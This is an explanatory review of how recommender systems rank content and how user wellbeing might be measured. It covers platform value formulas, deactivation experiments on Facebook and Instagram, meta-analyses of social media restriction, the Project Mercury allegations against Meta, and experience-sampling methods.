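# Measurable signals of user wellbeing for recommender systems and AI companions

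## How recommenders choose content and what wellbeing could mean

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items for each user from a pool too large to browse (videos on YouTube, songs on Spotify, posts on Instagram or X). Its designers have to choose something for it to maximise, and they have mostly chosen engagement, the behaviour a platform logs while people use it, such as clicks, likes, comments and watch time. These logs don't record wellbeing, which is roughly how well a person's life is going for them. Anyone who wants a recommender to serve wellbeing therefore needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. So do companies that want to serve wellbeing with companion chatbots, the conversational AIs people use for company, friendship, romance or emotional support.

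Recommender designers relied on ratings before they used engagement, according to *Beyond Engagement*, the record of a 2020 workshop held by Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include platforms and civil-society groups. In the mid-1990s GroupLens, one of the first recommenders, asked readers of the Usenet discussion forum to rate posts with a single keystroke, and Netflix began with star ratings. Most people would not rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to clicks and purchases, which required no extra effort from users. These signals were more plentiful than ratings but less direct, and most proposals for measuring wellbeing face the same tradeoff.

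### From billions of items to one feed

Meta (2023) described how it chooses content for Explore, the Instagram page where people discover new posts. Several retrieval sources each pull a few hundred items from a pool of billions. Some use simple rules, such as taking trending items. Others use a model that represents users and items as lists of numbers and finds items whose numbers are close to the user's. A light model then narrows thousands of candidates to the top 100, and a heavier model estimates the probability that the user will click, like or press "see less" on each. A formula combines these estimates into one score per item, the system sorts the items by score, and a last pass applies rules such as not showing the same author twice in a row. X uses a similar process, drawing one set of candidates from accounts the user follows and another from everyone else.

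Meta trains the number-matching model in the retrieval step to predict engagement too. A wellbeing term added only to the final formula would therefore reorder items that engagement predictions had already helped to select.

The formula itself is short. With three terms it reads:

Score = w(click) × P(click) + w(like) × P(like) − w(see less) × P(see less)

Each P is the model's estimate for one user and one item, and each w is a weight that sets how much the action counts. Meta calls this formula the value model, and its engineers describe the result as an approximation of the value an item brings to the user. "Value formula" is a convenient general name.

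Suppose a feed has room for one of two videos, a street argument or a lesson in baking bread. The weights on clicks and "see less" stay at 1, and only the weight on likes changes.

| Video | P(click) | P(like) | P(see less) | Score with like weight 1 | Score with like weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street argument | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Bread lesson | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.46 |

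The argument video ranks higher in the first case and the bread video ranks higher in the second. They tie when the like weight is exactly 2. The videos, the user and the predictions are the same throughout.

The weights that platforms use are sometimes public. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* noted that Twitter, now X, was the first major social platform to publish its formula. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, listed X's weights as of August 2026: 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the code, explains that these weights multiply predicted probabilities, so rare actions need large weights to matter. If a user has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of copying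 its link, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the link adds 0.020, even though the link's weight is forty times larger. The weights also changed that autumn. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread that follows the code releases, later versions raised the like to 0.708 and the penalty for a predicted "not interested" from 43.2 to 55.72.

*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reports that employees usually set the weights by hand, guided by experiments on live users, survey results and their own judgement.

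### What people do and what they say they want

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. A value formula built on engagement treats revealed preferences as the true ones. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that this systematically favours fast, emotional reactions over considered judgements. Fast reactions are more frequent and more alike from one person to the next, which makes them easier to predict, so a system that optimises for prediction will learn them best.

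Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises some direct evidence of a gap between users' values and what recommenders show them. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users on a standard list of 19 personal values, from humility to hedonism. They then scored the posts in each person's "Following" feed, which shows accounts the person chose, and in the algorithmic "For You" feed. Posts that clashed with a user's stated values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people replying to posts that anger them, which the system treats as interest.

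That is good evidence that behaviour and stated values differ, but it does not show that recommenders should favour the stated values. Bernstein does not want feeds that serve people only what they agree with. People also adjust their survey answers to sound more respectable, and changing a question's wording can change the result. Someone can also get exactly what they say they want and be no better off.

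### Five accounts of wellbeing

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a synthesis by academics and platform staff, found little consensus on how to define wellbeing and listed long-term wellbeing as a major open problem. *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being* (Docherty and Biega, 2022) divides the field into hedonic accounts, which concern feeling good; eudaimonic accounts, which concern living and functioning well; and structural accounts, which look to income, housing and other circumstances. A finer division is more useful for recommenders, because each of the accounts below has its own way of measuring wellbeing.

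| Account | What counts | A standard measure |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary affect | How good or bad a person feels right now | The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule: ratings of twenty mood words |
| Life satisfaction | A person's overall judgement of how their life is going | The Satisfaction with Life Scale: agreement with five statements such as "I am satisfied with my life" |
| Reflective preference | Getting what one wants after thinking it over | A direct question, such as whether a post was worth the user's time |
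| Functioning and relationships | Purpose, competence, good ties to others | The Flourishing Scale: eight statements about these areas |
| Absence of clinical symptoms | Freedom from depression, anxiety and similar conditions | The PHQ-9: how often nine symptoms of depression occurred in the past two weeks |

The label "standard" is too strong for some rows of the table. Docherty and Biega cite a count of 45 versions of eudaimonic wellbeing in the literature, with 63 different measures. Clinical scales are better defined because they are based on settled medical categories, but health is different from wellbeing because a person with no symptoms may still be lonely or bored.

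The accounts can disagree about a single evening. A nurse comes home tired, means to phone her sister, and watches comedy clips until one in the morning. She is laughing when a survey prompt arrives at eleven, so the evening is a success on momentary affect. The next day she says she would rather have made the call, which makes the evening a failure on reflective preference and a small loss on relationships. Her life satisfaction is unchanged, and so is her PHQ-9 score, which covers two weeks and is barely affected by one short night. A platform that scored the evening by her mood would show her more clips, while one that used her answer the next day would show her fewer. Better instruments would not settle the disagreement, because each of these measurements could be accurate.

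Docherty and Biega object more fundamentally that questionnaires of this kind assume people can report their own feelings reliably, and that they treat wellbeing as a private achievement when much of it depends on money, housing and health care. The second point is a good reason to doubt any promise that a better feed will make people flourish, but it is a weaker objection to using the same scales in a randomised comparison, where the two groups have similar rents and incomes on average and only the product differs.

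### Target, guardrail and audit

A platform can use a wellbeing measure as a target, a guardrail or an audit. If it is a target, the system maximises it. If it is a guardrail, it blocks any product change that would worsen the measure by more than a set amount. If it is an audit, someone measures it separately, outside the system, to check what the system has done.

According to Meta, engineers tune Explore by naming a goal metric and limiting how far certain other metrics may fall. An automated search then looks for the best settings within those limits, sometimes for more than a month. Stray and colleagues describe guardrails that protect an earlier improvement from later changes by other teams, and ongoing surveys to check whether the original aim is being met. For audits, Partnership on AI points to the engineering body IEEE's method of measuring users' wellbeing before and after a product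 change and comparing the difference with that in a group of non-users. Non-users may differ from users in many ways, so a randomly chosen group of users who keep the old version would be a better comparison.

How much data a platform needs depends on whether it uses a wellbeing measure as a target or for an audit. A target needs a value for every user and every candidate item, which no survey can supply directly. Platforms therefore train a model on the few answers they have to predict how everyone else would respond. Stray and colleagues warn that these predictions are themselves proxies, and that platforms must keep checking them against fresh answers. An audit can survey just a few thousand people and use questions far too long for a feed.

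A measure's role also determines how exposed it is to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone makes it the target. For example, test scores reflect learning less well once a pupil's promotion depends on them, because teachers start teaching to the test. Early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as a sign that the reader valued the article. Clicks do indicate some interest, but rewarding them also rewards clickbait, headlines that promise more than the article delivers. A measure used as a guardrail is under less pressure, which comes from teams looking for changes that just pass. A measure used for an audit is under the least, provided no one's pay depends on the result.

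### Four questions for any signal

A signal is valid if it tracks wellbeing and means the same thing for different people. Stray and colleagues give the example of dwell time, the seconds a person spends on an item. If older users read more slowly, dwell time will overstate how satisfied they are.

A test of wellbeing needs to be able to detect effects of realistic size, which are small for social media. Researchers usually express these effects in standard deviations (SD), the usual spread of a measure across people. One study cited by Stray and colleagues, which followed people over time without randomising them, linked social media use to a drop of 0.05 to 0.08 SD in self-reported mental health. By the standard formula, a two-group experiment needs about 1,600 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD, about 6,300 for 0.05 SD, and about 39,000 for 0.02 SD.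 Sample size matters a great deal for guardrails, because if a test is too small to detect a decline of 0.02 SD, ten changes that each cause such a decline can pass one after another and add up to 0.2 SD.

A signal that passes both tests may still be unusable if a platform can't collect it for enough people and items. People don't open an app to answer surveys, and those who answer differ from those who don't. Workshop participants who ran recommenders told Partnership on AI that only 1% or 2% of their users ever adjust a control. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which reports a workshop with staff from seven platforms, lists the quantity and quality of data among the main barriers to using such signals. Milli and colleagues modelled how scarcity affects the weight a signal should get. In their model, the best weight for a behaviour is proportional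 to its value-faithfulness (how much likelier the user is to do it with the better of two items) divided by the variance of the platform's predictions of it. A survey answer three times as faithful as a click, but with six times the variance, should get half the click's weight.

A signal may also become less reliable once a system optimises it, and the model by Milli and colleagues suggests that conclusions about this depend heavily on the assumptions. In the model, two producers compete for one user, and each can spend effort on coaxing out clicks or likes. Milli and colleagues find that how easily producers can manipulate a behaviour makes no difference to the user, because both put in equal effort and the efforts cancel. This result depends on the two producers facing identical costs, which a newspaper and a clickbait farm do not. It also depends on holding the true value of each item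 fixed and judging the user's outcome only by whether the better item comes first. If the competition made both items worse, the user's score in the model would stay the same.

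## Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

The most direct way to learn how a product affects its users is a deactivation experiment, in which researchers pay a randomly chosen group to stop using the product, then compare their wellbeing with that of people who kept it. This measures the effect of the whole product. It doesn't show which posts made people feel worse or how the feed should have ordered them, but it gives researchers a scale for judging the effects of smaller changes to the product. Most of the evidence concerns Facebook and Instagram, though *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) applies the same design to ChatGPT.

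### Four weeks without Facebook in 2018

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment run in the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The researchers showed recruitment advertisements to 1.9 million Facebook users, and about 2,700 took part. Each participant named the smallest payment they would accept to leave Facebook for the four weeks. The main comparison covers the 1,661 people who would accept $102 or less. The researchers paid a random share of them $102 to deactivate their accounts, and checked their public profile pages to see whether they had. More than 90% complied.

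By the end, those who left scored 0.09 SD higher on an index of subjective wellbeing. They reported being happier, less anxious and less depressed. They also said they spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Participants also answered daily text messages about how they felt, which provided a second measure of mood.

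Several weeks after the payments stopped, the paid group was still spending about a fifth less time on Facebook's mobile app than the control group. Wanting to please the researchers is a less obvious explanation for this than for a cheerful survey answer, although a month away may simply have broken a habit. Facebook called the research "one study of many on this topic", as quoted in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford-NYU study finds emotional and social benefits of disengaging from Facebook*.

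### Two larger experiments in 2020

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports a pair of experiments about twenty times the size of the earlier one. The team ran one on each platform before the 2020 US presidential election, and their 2025 working paper of the same title describes the design in detail.

Meta placed study invitations at the top of the feeds of 10.6 million Facebook users and 2.6 million Instagram users, all adults in the United States. Only people willing to leave the platform for $25 a week could enrol. The main analysis covers the 19,857 Facebook participants and 15,585 Instagram participants who had been using the platform for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay away for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay away for the first week only.

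Paying the control group to leave for a week reduced two risks. If only one group had deactivated, only that group would have seen itself as taking part in a study of quitting. Its members might then have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, or dropped out at a different rate. The week away also meant that both groups would experience any effect of the deactivation process itself, such as the nuisance of setting up other ways to reach friends. Because both groups were away for the first week, the experiments measure the effect of five extra weeks and cannot show what the first week did.

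In those five weeks, about 90% of the control group used the platform on any given day, compared with 15% to 20% of the group with the larger payment. Because some people came back early, Allcott and colleagues scaled up the difference between the groups. On Facebook, the larger payment cut days of use by 87% relative to the controls, so a raw difference of about 0.052 SD becomes an estimated 0.060 SD for leaving completely. Strictly, the estimate applies only to people who would leave for $150.

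In the final survey, participants reported how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, on a five-point scale from "never" to "all of the time". The researchers reversed the scores for depression and anxiety so that higher always meant better, then averaged the three scores into an index. In the table below, a p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if leaving had no effect.

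| Measure | Facebook: improvement (SD) | p-value | Instagram: improvement (SD) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index of all three | 0.060 | below 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.016 |
| Happiness | 0.064 | below 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.030 |
| Depression | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.156 |
| Anxiety | 0.028 | 0.110 | 0.024 | 0.205 |

The same experiments also measured political beliefs and voting, for a total of 61 main outcomes. With that many comparisons, some will look significant by luck. After the researchers corrected for this, the Facebook effect remained clear, but the corrected significance value for Instagram was 0.14, well above the 0.05 threshold they had set in advance. So the evidence that leaving Facebook improved mood is fairly strong, but for Instagram it is suggestive.

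The Facebook effect appeared mainly among people aged 35 and over. On Instagram it was largest for women aged 18 to 24, who improved by 0.111 SD, while no other group of Instagram users improved by half as much. Many people were already worried about Instagram's effect on young women, so this result is more believable than an unexpected one would be. But the researchers had not specified these subgroups before the experiment, and a test for differences among the four age and gender groups on Instagram gave a p-value of 0.062. Subgroup findings in this field have not always replicated. In a 2018 experiment, people who started out unhappier gained more from leaving Facebook, but the much larger 2020 experiments did not find a clear difference of that kind.

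Some participants let the researchers track their phone use. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on its app but only about 9 fewer minutes on apps overall, so roughly three quarters of the time moved to other apps. People who left Instagram moved essentially all of their Instagram time to other apps. The Instagram result therefore compares using Instagram with using TikTok, YouTube and web browsers more. If the improvement is real, time offline can't explain it, and some difference between the apps probably does. That is somewhat encouraging for anyone trying to improve a feed, because it suggests that what an app shows people can matter separately from how long they look at a screen.

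### How much 0.06 SD is

An improvement of 0.06 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Allcott and colleagues calculate that the average effect across both platforms and all three questions is equivalent to 3.8% of people moving up one step on the survey's answer scale, for instance from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Psychological interventions such as mindfulness training and cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 SD on average, so leaving Facebook had a little over a fifth of that effect.

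The effect looks larger against other comparisons. The control group's mood was 0.07 to 0.09 SD worse around the election than before or after it, and leaving either platform offset more than half of this. Among Americans aged 18 to 24, a similar measure of distress worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022. The estimated effect of leaving Instagram in this age group is about a sixth of that, but the effect of one person leaving for five weeks doesn't measure how much of the national trend Instagram caused.

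Allcott and Gentzkow (2025), in *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?*, called the effects meaningful but perhaps smaller than the fiercest critics of social media would expect. They acknowledged that their co-authors disagreed about how far the effects generalise. Marginal Revolution's *Is this a lot or a little?* was more sceptical, suggesting that Facebook and Instagram help people do practical things, such as staying in touch with friends, while causing "a very modest annoyance".

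The sceptical reading is somewhat persuasive because the index covers only mood. A woman who leaves Facebook may feel slightly calmer but miss news of a cousin's wedding, and three questions about happiness, depression and anxiety will measure the calm but probably not the loss of that news. But a small average effect is compatible with a large effect on a few people. If one person in twenty gained 1.2 SD from leaving and the other nineteen gained nothing, the average would also be 0.06 SD, and most people would consider that a serious problem for the one. The 2020 data neither establish nor rule out this pattern, since nobody can observe the same person both leaving and staying.

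### The sample needed to test a ranking change

The size of these effects determines whether a platform can use a wellbeing survey to judge changes to its feed. Suppose it surveys n people who have the new version and n who have the old one. Even if the change does nothing, the two averages will differ by chance, typically by about √(2/n) SD. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% threshold, the platform needs the effect to be about 2.8 times this chance variation. Solving for n gives a convenient rule:

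n ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the true effect in SD, and n is the number of completed surveys in each group.

| Effect to detect | Size (SD) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Average psychological intervention | 0.27 | 220 |
| Young women leaving Instagram | 0.111 | 1,300 |
| Leaving Facebook | 0.060 | 4,400 |
| Leaving Instagram | 0.041 | 9,500 |
| A hypothetical ranking change | 0.010 | 160,000 |

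Because the rule squares the effect, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Real experiments need more people than the rule gives if some participants don't comply or the groups are unequal. Although 13,480 people completed the final survey, the Instagram experiment was slightly too small for the effect it was measuring. Its p-value implies a standard error of about 0.017 SD, so an effect had to be at least about 0.05 SD for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

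A ranking change alters only part of what people see on an app they keep using, so its effect will often be a fraction of the effect of leaving. To detect an effect of 0.01 SD, the platform would need 320,000 completed surveys for one test. About 6% of the Facebook users who received the 2020 invitation clicked on it. At that rate, the platform would have to invite about five million people, and more in practice because some people who open a survey don't finish it. A company the size of Meta could do this for an occasional major redesign, but hardly for every adjustment to a weight in the value formula.

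The platform can reduce the number of people it needs by also surveying them beforehand. If their earlier answers have a correlation of 0.7 with their later ones, adjusting for the earlier answers roughly halves the sample. The platform can also test many changes together by keeping a holdout group of randomly chosen users on the old version for months. If six changes each lower mood by 0.01 SD and the effects add up, a comparison with the holdout group needs 4,400 people in each group. The platform would then learn that the six changes together did harm, but not which of them to undo.

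The 0.06 SD improvement is the net effect of losing everything about Facebook, good and bad. If the app makes people feel worse in some ways and better in others, a feed without the bad parts could improve mood by more than leaving does. Deactivation experiments can't separate the good effects from the bad, so a platform that wants to do so needs signals tied to particular posts or sessions.

### Why reviews of smaller trials disagree

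Other trials have been much smaller, and their results vary widely. Allcott and colleagues found seven trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week, including the 2018 experiment. The estimates ranged from 0.02 SD in a trial of 151 people to 0.47 SD in a trial of 140, with a weighted average of 0.11 SD.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, usually report larger effects than the 2020 experiments. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a preprint from June 2026, combines 35 trials with 7,160 participants in total. Restricting social media improved depressive symptoms by 0.22, anxiety by 0.19 and general wellbeing by 0.36, in units close to SD. Results varied widely between trials, and plausible values for the wellbeing effect ranged from 0.10 to 0.63.

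Part of the gap may come from the size of the trials. They average about 200 people, or 100 per group, and a trial that small reaches statistical significance only if it measures an effect of about 0.28 SD or more. If the true effect is 0.06 SD, every significant result will overestimate it several times over. If researchers or journals then favour significant results, the pooled average will be too high. But some of the gap could be real. Most participants in the 35 trials were of college age, and many trials restricted several platforms at once, which leaves people fewer other platforms to switch to. Longer restrictions were also associated with larger improvements in depression. The preprint estimates that a short-term worldwide reduction in use could relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms, which is a lot to infer from trials that mostly lasted one to three weeks and mostly involved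 students.

Other reviews have found no effect. *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes a meta-analysis in *Scientific Reports* in which people who gave up the platforms entirely felt neither better nor worse. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and also concluded that the average effect was no different from zero. Critics dispute how he coded the experiments. *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, published in the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt's newsletter After Babel, examines the trial that gave Ferguson his strongest evidence of a benefit from social media. Its participants spent 30 minutes walking on a treadmill, studying, using social media or sitting in a control condition. According to the article, Ferguson misread which condition was the control and recorded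 a benefit where the trial's researchers had reported the opposite.

If After Babel is right about the coding, correcting it would move the average towards harm. But including such a trial in the review is a more basic problem, because we can learn little about a month without Facebook from half an hour of scrolling in a laboratory. The 2020 experiments seem a better guide than any of these reviews to the size of the average effect of leaving one platform. Their Facebook experiment alone had more than twice as many participants as the 35 trials in the 2026 preprint, and Meta's records showed who had stayed away.

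### Daily limits, expectations and volunteers

Most people who want to use social media less don't delete their accounts, so a daily limit might be more realistic to test. In 2018 Melissa Hunt and colleagues asked students at the University of Pennsylvania to limit themselves to ten minutes a day on each of three platforms, and found that they were less lonely than students who used the platforms normally. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes the results of four experiments, due to appear in *Clinical Psychological Science*, that tried to repeat that finding.

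The first three experiments recruited 644 iPhone users under 30. The researchers asked some of them to limit their social media to, in most cases, 30 minutes a day for three weeks, and checked their use with screenshots from the phones' screen-time feature. Before the experiments, participants used social media for nearly three hours a day. Of the 346 people with a limit who supplied later data, only 10% stayed under 30 minutes a day in even one week. For the fourth experiment, with 229 people, the researchers raised the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders. More than half of those with the limit didn't meet it on any of the 21 days, and two people met it every day. Wellbeing did not differ between the groups in any of the experiments.

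These results give good reason to doubt that telling young adults to use their phones less will help them, but much weaker reason to doubt that using social media less would help, because in the fourth experiment the group with the limit did not use it significantly less than the control group. Even with perfect compliance, a sample of 229 people could reliably detect only effects of about 0.37 SD or larger, six times the effect of leaving Facebook. When people did keep to a limit, they often spent the time elsewhere. In *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance*, Collis and Eggers (2022) limited students to ten minutes of social media a day and found that they switched to instant messaging, with no reduction in total time on their devices and no significant change in wellbeing.

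The results may also depend on who takes part. Andrea Howard, the senior author of the four experiments, said there was no reason to expect a limit to help young adults with no particular wish to change. *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness* (Dolan, 2026) reports a trial in which a one-hour limit reduced loneliness among young adults who already had symptoms of depression and anxiety. Deactivation experiments also have a selection problem. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited in 2020 completed the study, and the researchers excluded at the start anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave. They weighted the sample to match other users on race, education, party and platform use, but weighting can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as already being fed up with Facebook.

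Another objection to every trial of this kind is that participants know whether they have left. In HealthDay's *One week less on social media linked to better mental health*, Ferguson said that volunteers would have known how the researchers expected them to behave and probably changed their answers to match. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* notes that people told only to use social media as usual have no reason to expect to feel better, so the study gave its control group an alternative activity.

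In 2020 the control group also left for a week, which partly addressed this problem. Placing the three mood questions in a long survey about politics probably also helped, because it made their purpose less obvious. Still, participants knew whether they had left for one week or six, and Allcott and colleagues say they cannot rule out that this influenced some answers. The effects are so small that if about one person in twenty-five marked themselves one step happier because they thought they ought to be, that alone would produce most of the result.

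### One person leaving and everyone leaving

The trials remove social media for a few weeks from people who have used it for years, while almost everyone around them keeps using it. In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) argues that this doesn't test whether social media was a main cause of the decline in teenagers' mental health since about 2012, because that claim is about a whole generation joining young and staying on for years. Felton is responding to sceptics, who often argue that if the claim were true, quitting would help far more than it does.

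Each of these differences could make the trial's estimate too small. A girl who has spent two years comparing herself with influencers may keep doing so long after she deletes the app, so quitting may not reverse the effects of joining. Three weeks may be too short for the habit to fade. But the effect could also shrink over a longer period, as Felton acknowledges, because the improvement from quitting may wear off once the novelty has gone.

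Felton gives most weight to the girl's friends staying. They may show her posts at lunch, or pass on anxieties they picked up online. If they make their plans in a group chat, quitting could leave her more isolated, a collective trap in which each person stays because the others do. Felton compares her to the only person to quit smoking in a badly ventilated building full of smokers, but stresses that the comparison is about exposure and does not imply equal harm.

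Felton's formal definitions make the gap precise. Write W(quit, stay) for her wellbeing if she quits and everyone else stays, and use the same notation for the other cases. Then:

Effect of quitting alone = W(quit, stay) − W(stay, stay)

Effect of everyone quitting = W(quit, quit) − W(stay, stay)

Subtracting the first from the second leaves W(quit, quit) − W(quit, stay), which is what she gains from other people quitting if she has quit too. An ordinary trial recruits scattered individuals, so it provides almost no information about this gain. That gain might be close to zero or several times the effect of quitting alone.

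Researchers can learn more by randomising whole groups, such as schools or circles of friends. Felton cites one recent trial of this type, by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani, as suggestive evidence that larger interventions have larger effects per person. Only about a third of the surrounding group members in that trial deactivated their accounts, so it did not test what happens when everyone leaves.

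The argument shows that small effects in trials are poor evidence against large effects on a generation. The small effects are not evidence for large ones either, and Felton does not claim that they are. The trials are still informative for an adult deciding whether to leave Facebook, because that adult's friends will stay.

The same reasoning applies to the tests that platforms run on their own feeds. A platform usually tries a new ranking on randomly chosen users whose friends keep the old one. If the new ranking would lead people to post fewer angry messages once everyone had it, users in the test would still be reading posts that their friends wrote for the old feed, and the test would miss most of the benefit. The platform could randomise by town or school instead, but it would need a much larger sample. People in the same place tend to resemble each other, so each extra person from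 a town adds less information than someone chosen at random. With 500 people per town and a correlation of only 0.01 between their answers, the standard correction multiplies the required sample by about six. Detecting an effect of 0.01 SD would then take nearly a million people per group.

### Project Mercury

Meta also ran a deactivation study. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes it based on a filing by American school districts in a lawsuit against Meta and other platforms. According to the filing, Meta's researchers worked with the survey company Nielsen in 2020 on a study code-named Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

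The school districts allege that Meta then called off further work and internally attributed the findings to the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee reportedly insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that staying silent would be like tobacco companies withholding their research on cigarettes. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of relying on "cherry-picked quotes". When the filing appeared in November 2025, the underlying documents were not public and Meta had asked the court to strike them.

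Meta's objection is reasonable in principle. Participants who had read for years that Facebook was bad for them might have expected to feel better without it and answered accordingly, which is Ferguson's complaint about such trials in general. The public account gives no sample size, effect size or description of the control group, so outsiders can't judge how serious the flaw was. The obvious remedy would have been a better-controlled study, and Meta was taking part in one that same year, the election experiments. Their control group spent a week away to reduce this problem, and the results showed small improvements in the same direction.

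The two projects also differed in who controlled the results. In the election experiments, unpaid outside academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and the agreement barred Meta from blocking publication. The filing mentions no such arrangement for Project Mercury, whose findings became public only because a lawsuit forced Meta to hand over documents.

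## Asking people how they feel several times a day

Experience sampling tracks people over hours, whereas deactivation experiments measure the effect of a whole product over several weeks. Researchers ask people several times a day, usually by phone, what they have been doing and how they feel, then look for a link between the two. They have used the method with users of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and, more recently, ChatGPT. A ranking system would need a measure of someone's mood soon after they looked at particular content, and experience sampling comes closer to that than a final survey does.

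### From a phone prompt to a regression

Researchers first decide when to prompt people. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2013), in *Facebook Use Predicts Declines in Subjective Well-Being in Young Adults*, divided the hours between 10 a.m. and midnight into five windows of 168 minutes and texted each participant at a random time in each. Random timing keeps people from preparing for the question and spreads the answers over the whole day. Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, studied pupils who could not use their phones in lessons, so on school days the study's app sent one prompt before school, two during breaks and three afterwards.

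The questions have to be short, because people will answer them dozens of times. Kross and colleagues asked five, each with a slider from 0 to 100: how people felt, how worried they were, how lonely they were, how much they had used Facebook since the last text, and how much they had talked to others in person or by phone. The mood question always came first, so that thinking about Facebook would not affect the answer. Beyens and colleagues asked pupils "How happy do you feel right now?" on a scale from 1 to 7, and how many minutes of the past hour they had spent on each of three apps.

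Researchers then check compliance, the share of prompts that people answer. It was about 83% in both studies. People may skip prompts when they are busy, asleep or upset, which would make the missing answers matter more than if people skipped at random.

*Momentary Mood and Affiliation Following Social Interactions in the Digital Age* (2026) cites a study in which 42% of participants overestimated their time online and 26% underestimated it. The paper's own participants supplied screenshots of their phones' screen-time totals, which are more accurate than memory but don't show whether someone opened Instagram before or after reporting a bad mood. With a log of when each app was used, researchers can tell the order by counting the minutes on each app in the hour before a prompt and the hour after it.

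The last step is to separate differences within a person from differences between people. Heavy users of an app may be lonelier than light users even if nobody becomes lonelier by opening it. A typical regression handles this by measuring each person's use against their own average, which researchers call person-centring:

Mood(i,t) = a(i) + b(i) × (Use(i,t) − AverageUse(i)) + c × AverageUse(i) + d × Mood(i,t−1) + e(i,t)

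- Mood(i,t) is what person i reports at prompt t, and Mood(i,t−1) is what they reported at the prompt before.
- a(i) is the person's own baseline, which allows for some people being more cheerful than others.
- Use(i,t) is their use of the app shortly before prompt t, and AverageUse(i) is their average across the study.
- b(i) is the within-person slope: how far the person's mood shifts for each extra unit of use above their own average.
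- c is the between-person slope: how mood differs between people whose average use differs.
- d measures how much of the previous mood carries over.
- e(i,t) is everything else that affected the answer, from a headache to good news.

Suppose Ana spends 20 minutes of a typical hour on the app and Ben spends 50. Both report 50 minutes at the same prompt. Ana is 30 minutes above her average, so with a slope of −0.01 the model predicts that her mood will be 0.3 points lower than it would be at her average use. Ben is at his average, so the model predicts no shift.

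Kross and colleagues included previous mood in their model and left out pairs of answers that spanned a night. Beyens and colleagues did not include previous mood, so their slopes describe how use and mood were related at about the same time.

The two slopes often differ. In *Investigating Heterogeneity in (Social) Media Effects*, Valkenburg, Beyens and Keijsers (2024) collected examples from their team's studies of Dutch adolescents. The figures below are standardised, so 0.10 means that the outcome is 0.10 standard deviations (SD) higher when use is one SD higher.

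| Use and outcome | Between people | Within a person |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing social media and wellbeing | −0.12 | 0.00 |
| Using social media and distraction | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Browsing social media and inspiration | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Using Instagram with close friends and feeling close to them | 0.17 | −0.07 |

The sign changes in the last two rows. Adolescents who used Instagram more with close friends felt closer to them than other adolescents did, but each felt slightly less close than usual when using it more. A platform that compared heavy users with light users could therefore get even the direction of an effect wrong.

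### Small average effects

Kross and colleagues texted 82 young adults in Ann Arbor, Michigan, several times a day for two weeks to ask how they felt. The more someone had used Facebook between two texts, the worse they felt at the second, after allowing for how they had felt at the first. The slope was 0.08 on scales of 0 to 100, so an increase of 30 points in Facebook use, about one standard deviation (SD), predicted a mood 2.4 points worse, or a little under 0.1 SD. Talking to people directly predicted a better mood, with a slope about twice as large.

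People who used Facebook more during the two weeks also lost life satisfaction relative to people who used it less. But the group's average rose slightly, from 4.96 to 5.13, so the result does not mean that Facebook users in general were becoming less satisfied.

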